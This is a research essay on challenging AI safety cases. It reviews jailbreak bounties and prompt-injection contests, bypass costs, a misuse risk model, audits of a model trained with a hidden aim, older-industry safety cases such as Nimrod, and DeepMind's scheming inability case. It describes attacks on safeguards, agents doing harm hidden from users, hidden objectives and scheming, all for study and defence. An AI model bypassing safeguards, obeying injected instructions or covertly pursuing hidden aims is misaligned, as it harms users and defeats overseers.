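A language model can search for objections without fatigue, so developers could use one to look for gaps that people miss. *CoDefeater* (2024) was an early test of this. Barrett and colleagues suggest that safety case authors use models in their own first round of criticism. This seems fairly safe, because people can check each suggestion and a bad one wastes only a little time.

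Like any null result, a model's failure to find flaws in a safety case is weak evidence that the case is sound until someone has tested the model on safety cases with planted flaws. There is still little evidence from such tests. A long list of plausible objections from the model can't replace them, because it may leave out the objection that matters.

Barrett and colleagues used a panel of models for a different job, judging objections. The panel consisted of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. It followed the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The panel stopped when its estimates were close enough together, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

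To check the method, Barrett and colleagues gave the panel 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all dating from after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This was a good result for a small model, particularly since the human forecasts were sometimes more than six months more recent than its training data. The copies also tended to disagree more on questions that the panel got wrong, though this pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). If it holds up, developers could use disagreement to decide which questions to give to people.

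Calibration is a limited test, however. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The panel may have had a similar problem with the cyber safety case, where it gave most of the objections nearly the same probability. When Barrett and colleagues ran it ten times on each objection, the standard deviations were only four to seven percentage points. They regard this consistency as a strength, but 50 copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

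The objections are also harder to check than the Metaculus forecasting questions, which have a definite answer by a certain date. For example, the panel put the objection that serious attacks "may stay undisclosed" at 69%, but it isn't clear whether a single undisclosed attack would make this true or whether it would take a widespread pattern.

Barrett and colleagues suggest adding human experts to the panel, and today's models are far stronger than GPT-4o-mini. A developer could easily test any such panel by including a few clearly absurd objections and a few known to be right. It could also ask half the model copies how likely serious attacks are to stay undisclosed, and the other half how likely they are to become public. If both halves answered about 69%, the figure would mostly reflect how plausible the sentence sounds.

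## Adversarial tests of AI safeguards

Developers protect models against misuse by training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and banning suspicious accounts. Since 2025, companies, governments and contest organisers have run large tests in which people attack these safeguards, often for prize money. Attackers have eventually bypassed most of the safeguards, but the effort has ranged from ten minutes to a hundred hours, and that range matters more for a safety case than the fact that bypasses exist.

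### Anthropic's classifiers

Some of the most detailed results concern Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic trains on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that 405 people were invited to attack an early version and about 183 actively took part. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most harmful requests in a subject. Anthropic set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 per report. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and earned $95,000 in total.

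None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions to that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports combined.

The early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then built filters against chemical weapons that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks. The bounty hunters never attacked these later filters. A developer who cited both the 4,720 hours and the 0.38 points in support of one product would be combining results from two different systems.

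Sharma and colleagues excluded one report that at first looked like a general bypass because it depended on a programming error that let users receive a little more text after the filter had flagged an answer. Excluding it is fair if the claim is that the filter recognises harmful content, but the error is evidence against a claim that the whole product withholds such content.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared four later systems using eight questions. A bypass counted as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

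| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses that answered all eight | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Single filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The people who found the four general bypasses of the previous generation reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, and the one general bypass of the single filter reportedly took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk bypass, which took 30 hours.

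The final system costs about a thirtieth as much to run as the previous generation. The evidence that it is harder to beat is weaker than it looks, because people made far fewer attempts to beat it than they did with the previous generation. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.1 general bypasses on average. If the attempts were independent, there would be a 32% chance of seeing none even if the new system were no better. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between tests.

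Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find general bypasses of the two-stage filter, using automated tools and substantial effort. The zero for that system therefore reflects only what the bounty hunters could do.

### Public competitions

Competitions attract far more people than a company could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (models that act through software tools) to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded across 22 models, or 3.4% of all attempts. The published success rate is 12.7% because the organisers divided by user sessions instead. Both figures are legitimate, but a safety case author would prefer the lower one. When the researchers reused a selection of the attacks and allowed ten tries at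 each forbidden behaviour, the success rate for most models came close to 100%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which participants attacked AI agents through instructions hidden in the emails, files or web pages the agents read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

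The number of successful attacks on each model rose at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. But they could adapt an attack that had worked on one model and try it on another, so many of the later successes may not have been new kinds of failure.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess. But a more skilled group might have done better under the same rules, so "upper bound" is too strong. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool than the products people use.

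Layers of defence do seem to help. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only about 34%, or 74 people, solved the last one, which had several layers. This result would support a safety case claiming that such layers stop most hobbyists, but it would refute a claim that they stop everyone.

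The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe now runs repeatedly, with new scenarios and current models, because developers soon learn little from old attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by a developer that is sponsoring a related public bounty, lists rounds up to August 2026. Attackers have often adapted to and broken defences that scored perfectly on their designers' own tests.

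### How much a bypass costs

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute had found a general bypass for every system it had tested. It also compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, but the fortyfold difference in time shows that safeguards can get much better.

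The improvement has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models aren't reliably harder to attack. In AISI's data, capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and AISI thinks the main factor is how much work a company puts into its defences.

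In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produces general bypasses of the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

The newest comparison across companies is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., July 2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI. The researchers tried the same 1,500 attacks on several companies' flagship models. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from a stock of known components, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The researchers counted an attack as a general bypass if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects.

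| Model | Bypasses among 1,000 random attacks | Bypasses among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

In its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI gives the $14,000 figure and warns that it is "not a certificate of safety". The figure is the estimated minimum cost for someone who draws attacks at random from the same stock. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they say can work particularly well against the strongest defences.

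The automated judge may also have undercounted successes, since it missed about 24% of the answers that people counted as real bypasses. If it missed the same share of a strong attack's successes, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, just short of the 75% threshold. The misses may not be spread so evenly, but a challenger would want to see how close the best failed attacks came to the threshold.

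### A claim that survives a bypass

Given this record, a developer can't credibly claim that no bypass of a public model exists. A more defensible claim is that any bypass will take an attacker at least a certain amount of effort, and that the developer will notice and fix it within a certain time.

Making bypasses hard to find and repairing them quickly are each of little use alone. The first person to find a bypass may spend a hundred hours on it and then post it online, where anyone can use it. A quick repair limits how long they can use it, but achieves little if the next bypass costs $58. If each bypass takes 30 hours to find and stops working a day later, an attacker spends more time searching than using what he finds.

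A red team's successful bypass can support the author's case when the claim is of this kind. If the claim is that a bypass takes at least 30 hours of expert work, a capable team that needs 40 hours supports it, while a team that needs ten minutes refutes it.

But the author must now also show how quickly the developer notices a bypass. The developer's records contain only the bypasses that somebody noticed, so the average delay in them is probably shorter than the true average. A better test would be to have a red team secretly use a bypass and time the monitoring staff's response.

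### Turning hours into risk

The misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows how a developer could defend a claim of this kind. It starts with how many harmful requests red-teamers get answered, working in any order, and how long that takes them. When the developer would have banned a red-teamer, it instead tells them so and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

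The next step is to estimate the yearly harm from novices' attempts:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The chance of success after *t* days of work is *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The integral is therefore the average chance of success.

Safeguards enter the formula as lost time. Suppose a novice needs *r* answers and would ask for *Q* a day. With an unprotected assistant, that takes *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards it takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the time the red team's results imply for getting *r* answers past them. The model assumes that the novice ends up equally far along in both cases:

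*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days).

The developer then subtracts the harm that novices would cause with no assistant at all, and what remains is the assistant's own contribution.

Suppose 100 novices try each year. Half give up after 30 days, 40% after 90 and 10% after 180. With an unprotected assistant, each novice's chance of success grows by one percentage point every 30 days, which gives 2.3 successes a year. With no assistant, it grows a fifth as fast, which gives 0.46. If a novice must spend three days getting past the safeguards for every day of useful help, progress is a quarter as fast as with the unprotected assistant, which gives about 0.58. The safeguarded assistant therefore adds about 0.12 successes a year compared with no assistant.

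After release, the red team keeps looking for new bypasses, including any for sale on black markets, and the developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a general bypass suddenly appeared. With their example figures, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month deadline looked short enough.

### Where a challenger would press

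The formula rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false, but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious enough figures. A challenger could object to each of them.

| Assumption | Possible objection |
|---|---|
| Novices need at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm | Some attacks may need only a few answers |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | A published bypass may tempt more people to try, all at once |
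| Attempts are independent | People share methods and learn from one another's mistakes |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It might also talk a novice out of a hopeless plan and into a better one |
| Novices ask the same questions in the same order, with or without safeguards | They may look up the blocked answers elsewhere and use the assistant for the rest |
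| Novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more | Extra answers might help them check the first ones |

The red team's hours are probably the best place to start, because the result is very sensitive to them. If getting past the safeguards in the example takes one day for every day of help instead of three, the assistant adds six times as many successes, or 0.69 a year. An error of that size is quite possible. The case requires red-teamers to be more competent on average than individual novices, which is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because a novice with $30,000 could pay an expert for seven hours' work. Cunningham and colleagues' footnote also describes a bounty programme that missed what better-equipped experts found.

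A developer could also make the same safeguards look much stronger or weaker by changing the mix of requests. In Sharma and colleagues' test, only four reports had an acceptable answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 had one to the easiest.

A challenger should also ask when each period starts. The developer's month begins when it identifies the growing risk, but the simulation's three months begin when the bypass appears, so the developer has two months to notice the bypass. A group that keeps its bypass private might go undetected for longer than that. Clymer and colleagues agree that a month would be far too slow for an attack that takes only days.

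In the example, expert assessment is the only evidence for several claims, such as the claim that the requests are representative. No red team can attack that assessment directly, but since experts are often overconfident, a challenger could ask each expert for a separate estimate and the reasons for it. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and advise particular caution when a safety case depends heavily on its details.

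### Planted flaws

In all these tests, nobody knows how many bypasses the attackers missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden aim: to do whatever it believed the automated scoring systems used in training would reward, even where those systems were known to be wrong. Four teams that didn't know about this aim had three days to investigate the model. The three teams that could study its internal workings and training data discovered the aim, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

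This gives a rough estimate of how much a failed search by such a team lowers the odds that a model has a hidden aim. If a team finds a planted aim 75% of the time, a failed search divides those odds by four. But with only four teams, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 99%, and at 19% a failed search divides the odds by only about 1.2. All four teams also examined the same flawed model, so the exercise can't show how often they would raise a false alarm about a sound one.

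*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) later tested AI agents on the same problem. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of runs, and combining findings from many runs raised this to 42%. Today's models would probably do better.

Developers could test bounty programmes in the same way, by secretly weakening a filter before the programme starts and counting how many participants find the weakness. The programming error in Anthropic's 2025 test created such a weakness by accident. At least one participant exploited it in a report, which shows that the programme could find a serious flaw, but not how many of the 183 active participants missed it.

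## Safety cases and burdens of proof in older industries

Other industries have used safety cases for decades, so they offer evidence of what happens when nobody seriously tries to refute one. The best-documented failure involved a British military aircraft whose safety case had listed the fatal hazard.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel that had most likely overflowed during the refuelling collected in a bay next to one of the tanks and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no system for putting it out.

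*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the danger to design decisions made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. New rules in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

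According to the Review's executive summary, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team failed to read BAE's reports carefully and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. Army Technology reported that the project team's leader later said the team had graded an explosion in that bay "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

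A challenger would not have needed much skill to defeat this safety case, because it depended on the claim that somebody had assessed and dealt with every serious hazard, and the reports showed that this was false. The project team and QinetiQ approved it after reviews that had almost no chance of finding a problem, so even together their approvals were very weak evidence that it was sound.

Haddon-Cave put much of the blame on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The first 20 years came before the aircraft had permanent refuelling equipment, and the aircraft were now older and flying more missions. The record also included many fuel leaks that people had come to regard as normal. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk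 and prevented the loss. This is plausible, since H73 was already on the list.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, lists twelve common faults of military safety cases. Several would also hinder a challenger. The documents were long and obscure, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and presented arguments that a system was safe without examining what might make it unsafe. Auditors mostly checked whether people had followed the process. At the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector had similarly testified that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

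Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the military to keep them, but he wanted them to be much shorter and written in-house. He also wanted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to help write them, since few of those at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to show that they were meant to manage risk and not to assume safety. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to his statement of December 2009, but it rejected risk cases. This rejection is weak evidence against Clymer and colleagues' proposal for risk cases in AI, though Feakins and colleagues cite it, because the two ideas share little except the name. In Haddon-Cave's risk case, the people responsible for the aircraft would argue that they had the risks under control, whereas an AI risk case would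 argue that the system is dangerous.

### Should reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe?

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks this aim biases authors, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports their argument and overlook evidence that doesn't. Regulators who read the argument may adopt the author's way of thinking when they should be attacking the argument. Leveson wants engineers and reviewers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

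Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that this bias exists. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) asks authors to examine why a system may be unsafe, and warns that writing the case after the system is finished increases the pressure to approve it. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) recommends that engineers first carry out hazard analyses, which succeed by finding ways for the system to fail, and then argue that they have dealt with what they found. This should help, but it would not have been enough for the Nimrod, where engineers found the hazard but misclassified it.

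Bloomfield and Rushby point out that outside reviewers usually arrive late and only occasionally, so they want safety case authors to consider the opposite of each claim as they write. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, relies more on the regulator. He helped regulate North Sea oil platforms for ten years, and says the British and Australian systems require regulators to challenge safety cases rigorously precisely because of confirmation bias. He criticises Leveson for neglecting this.

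Engineers also argued about the problem on a mailing list in 2014. One, who had worked on the safety case for a three-year rail project, agreed with Leveson about the bias but thought it affected every kind of regulation. Peter Ladkin asked why the bias did not cripple civil aviation if it was so serious. The American aviation regulator lets approved engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, check designs on its behalf. His argument looks weaker after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 and a congressional investigation criticised the delegation of safety checks to Boeing's own employees. Matthew Squair said that he would trust safety cases more if they had to go through "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more still if they were written to show that the system was unsafe.

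Leveson's advice concerns how reviewers should search, and regulators can follow it without changing who bears the burden of persuasion. A reviewer can do her best to show that a model is dangerous, fail, and still reject the safety case because the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe. If she had to prove the danger, every failed search would lead to approval, however bad the search was. Buhl and colleagues avoid this by starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe.

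### Flaws in published safety cases

The Nimrod's safety case was unusually bad, but more careful ones also contain errors. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two were preliminary arguments about European air traffic, and the third was about a proposed store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, which had to stay safe for ten million years. Two reviewers read each argument separately, marked the faulty reasoning, and then agreed on which of their comments were right.

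| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(The first reviewer also marked a third passage in the waste case, but both later decided that its reasoning was sound.)

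Most of the errors were ordinary. In the first example, the claim that the design of the pilots' training was valid was supported by four statements, three of which established only that somebody had specified parts of the training. In the second, the claim that the whole airspace would be safe was based on the safety of each region, without considering handovers of aircraft between controllers in adjacent regions. A safety case for AI agents would contain the same mistake if it relied on tests of each agent alone and ignored how the agents interact.

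The small overlap between the reviewers may be the most important result. The method for estimating missing threats from two people's lists also works for errors. For the whole-airspace case, it gives an estimate of about 20 errors (10 × 8 / 4), so the two reviewers together may have missed six. The first case is harder to judge because one faulty step recurred many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. If that type of error is excluded, A found ten errors and B found three, with none in common. Either many errors remained or the reviewers disagreed about what to look for. In both situations, it is weak evidence that an argument is sound if one reviewer finds no errors in it.

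Greenwell and colleagues examined only the reasoning, so their counts don't show that any of the systems was unsafe. They also listed 33 types of fallacy as a guide for reviewers. They left out deliberate deception and wishful thinking because they thought these were unlikely to appear in a safety argument. That assumption was generous, given that BAE's conduct at the Nimrod handover meetings was deliberate. A reviewer who works only from the list would have no reason to look for similar conduct.

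### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases work. The largest study of the question is a 2017 report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, who reviewed the literature and interviewed people who use assurance cases (a broader term that includes safety cases). They identified seven claimed benefits, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and make it clearer who is responsible for what. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) calls the report a valuable step but notes that the interviews recorded people's views of their own work and that the literature contained very little systematic research.

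Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". Their judgment carries some weight because they work at the University of York, where much of the theory of safety cases originated. They add that most safety methods have the same problem. They think researchers should ask whether, and when, safety cases do better than alternatives such as detailed technical rules. Five years later, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) still wrote in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that industries adopt safety cases because they look sensible, not because conclusive evidence shows that they are useful.

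Accident statistics don't settle the question either. Leveson claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data don't support her. He preferred a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore safety case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. It also found mixed opinions about safety culture and some complaints about cost. Better hazard identification can help reduce accidents, but it doesn't show that accidents fell.

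Major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases work. Suppose safety cases halve the rate of disasters in an industry from one every ten years to one every twenty. Over the next thirty years, the industry would have at most one disaster 56% of the time with safety cases and 20% of the time without them. Seeing at most one disaster would therefore multiply the odds that safety cases work by less than three, and other changes over that period could also explain it.

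Regulators who require safety cases for AI therefore can't justify them by pointing to a proven record. Wilkinson instead defends safety cases offshore on the grounds that rules could never have kept up with changes in the technology. He contrasts the offshore industry with American nuclear submarines, which Leveson had used as a comparison. Detailed rules work for submarines because one organisation runs a few similar classes of boat. Frontier AI changes even faster than offshore drilling, so Wilkinson's argument probably applies to it too.

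### Two legal rules for dividing the burden

Britain and the United States have both had to decide how much a challenger must show before a company has to defend its safety measures. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 40, an employer charged with failing to do this must prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". The employer has to show only that this is more likely than not. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that the rule was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because employers know what they did and why.

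*R v Chargot*, a 2008 House of Lords decision, shows how much this helps the prosecution. A worker in Lancashire had died when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over and its load of earth buried him. The defendants argued that the prosecution had to identify and prove their specific failings, but the Lords held that it only had to prove that the work had exposed him to a real risk, not a trivial or fanciful one. The defendants then had to prove that they had done everything reasonably practicable, but they failed to do so.

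Opponents of American nuclear plants have to do more. The company that applies for a licence normally "has the burden of proof", under the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). But an opponent can get a hearing only by filing a contention, a written objection that meets strict conditions. In the rules as they stood in 2025, when a presidential order told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, an opponent had to:

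- state the specific issue and explain the basis for the objection
- show that the issue was within the scope of the hearing and could affect the decision
- cite supporting facts or expert opinion, with the documents they came from
- identify the disputed parts of the application, or say what was missing and why the law required it
- give enough information to "show that a genuine dispute exists".

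The NRC tightened these rules in 1989 because its licensing boards were holding hearings on objections that were little more than speculation. In a 1999 decision about the Oconee plant in South Carolina, it ruled that opponents had to explain what was wrong with the application, and could not merely point out that NRC staff had asked the company for more information.

Water had corroded the steel shell around the reactor at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. When the owner applied to run the plant for another 20 years, citizens' groups objected that it did not plan enough measurements of the shell's thickness. The owner promised more, which made the objection moot. The groups then filed a new contention, and the licensing board accepted only the part arguing that measuring every four years was not often enough. The owner had the burden of persuading the board on that point, and succeeded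 after a hearing in 2007. The groups also argued that the "reasonable assurance" of safety required by law meant 95% confidence. The NRC refused in 2009 to define it as any percentage, and a federal court upheld the licence in 2011.

The groups lost the case, but their first objection had already led the company to promise more testing. A specific objection can therefore make a system safer even if it doesn't defeat the safety case.

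The two rules place different demands on the challenger largely because they apply at different times. A British prosecutor usually acts after somebody has been hurt and can point to a risk that existed. An opponent of a nuclear licence acts before any harm has occurred, so the NRC asks for a reason to think something might go wrong. A graded rule for objections to safety cases would likewise distinguish demonstrated failures from supported doubts.

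The nuclear rule would be harder to apply to frontier AI. NRC staff review the safety of every application whether or not anyone objects, so they still examine an issue when a contention about it is rejected. Opponents can also read most of the application. If an AI developer published only a summary of its safety case and no regulator had checked the rest, a challenger often couldn't say which part was wrong, and a strict filter on objections would mostly protect the developer.

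### Intelligent adversaries

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases come from the wrong fields. Aircraft and nuclear plants are hard to make safe mainly because they have huge numbers of parts, but engineers understand those parts and can test them. An AI system may have only a few components, and nobody understands the main one very well. The larger difference is that the serious risks from AI involve an adversary, either a person misusing the model or the model itself. Unlike an accidental failure such as a fuel leak, an adversary looks for the weakest safeguard. Shlegeris regards attempts to adapt safety cases to adversaries as experimental.

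The literature on security assurance cases, which apply the same kind of structured argument to deliberate attacks, largely supports him on that last point. Feakins and colleagues quote an early survey by Alexander and colleagues, who found "significant differences" between safety and traditional security and practical difficulties in moving from one to the other. In 2021 Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato reviewed 51 papers on security assurance cases and found much on why such cases matter but little tested guidance on writing them. Nevertheless, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434, has required a "cybersecurity case" since 2021.

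One person who replied to Shlegeris said the argument for requiring safety cases doesn't depend on the aircraft example. They argued that if companies had to show that risks were below an acceptable level before going ahead, they would do more safety research and feel less pressure to race each other. This is a good reason for the requirement. But another participant pointed out that supporters who rely on it shouldn't describe the requirement as standard practice in high-stakes industries, because those industries mostly don't face adversaries.

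Another reply was that the difficulty reflects a lack of skill, not a permanent feature of AI. On this view, alignment research is largely an effort to make AI systems that don't become adversaries, and if it succeeds, a safety case for them could look more like one for an aircraft. Shlegeris accepted that he had overlooked this possibility. AI systems would still face human attackers even if alignment research succeeded.

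A third participant thought that developers could probably use outside controls, monitoring and experiments on deliberately misaligned models to reduce the risk from very powerful but poorly understood systems to between 1% and 5%, and could write a safety case saying so. He called that level of risk horrifying. It is also far above what regulators accept for aircraft, so a document could have the form of an aviation safety case but give far less assurance.

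An adversary mostly changes which claims a safety case author can defend. The author can still make claims about how much effort an attack takes, like those in Clymer and colleagues' misuse case. But these go out of date faster than claims about aircraft, because a newly published attack can weaken every similar system overnight, while metal corrodes at a rate that engineers can measure. Shlegeris's objection is therefore a strong reason not to base confidence in AI safety cases on their use in aviation, but a weaker reason to stop asking developers for a structured argument.

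### What AI safety cases leave out

Some safety engineers have almost the opposite complaint, that AI researchers have borrowed too little from their field. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI leave out much of the method that the name refers to. Buhl and colleagues and Clymer and colleagues both justify safety cases by their use in safety-critical industries. That justification fails if AI developers adopt none of the techniques those industries use.

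Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the timing of AI safety cases. In established industries, work on a safety case begins with the system's design and continues until the system is retired, whereas AI developers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which manufacturers test for bird strikes but make safe mainly through decisions throughout the design. In their view, a frontier developer in effect calls a model safe because it looked for problems at the end and didn't find any.

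A case of that kind rests largely on null results, with all their weaknesses. A developer who removed material about dangerous pathogens from the training data, and kept records of doing so, would have a further reason to think the model lacks the relevant knowledge, one that doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried. This argument wouldn't be completely independent of testing, since the developer still has to test whether the removal worked, but the whole case would no longer fail just because the model hid its knowledge during tests.

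Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how AI researchers construct their arguments. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Another proposal is to write a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but this could hide problems that arise from how the stages interact. Feakins and colleagues also reject the suggestion that arguments about a company's training and safety culture matter only for less capable systems. The Nimrod inquiry's findings support this view, because cost-cutting, reorganisation and careless supervision contributed as much to that safety case's failure as any technical mistake.

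Habli and colleagues add that frontier AI cases usually consider what a model can do apart from any particular use. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on a chat model needs to know how doctors will use the tool's answers, which a case about bioweapons doesn't cover. They propose a larger safety case that combines arguments about the model, the system around it and the ethical trade-offs. This would cover more hazards, but its author would have more claims to defend.

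The critique is persuasive about starting earlier but less persuasive about following tradition in general. Aircraft designers can often calculate how a part will behave before they build it, but AI developers usually can't predict what a change in training will do, so they will have to rely on late testing more than other engineers would like. There is also little evidence that the established method works. The Nimrod had a hazard list, an independent adviser and a safety case that took about four years, but nobody read the safety case properly. AI developers have good reason to copy the practices that would have caught hazard H73, such as involving the people who operate the system and making reviewers read the evidence, but they shouldn't assume that the rest of the tradition works just because it is old.

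## An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming inability case

In April 2026, outside reviewers published a detailed critique of a safety case that Google DeepMind had written about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case is short enough to follow step by step, and the reviewers recorded how long they spent on it, so their review gives some idea of how much work a challenger has to do.

The safety case is part of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a May 2025 paper by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Phuong and colleagues made an inability argument, that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm even if it had such aims.

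### Two abilities and sixteen tests

The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

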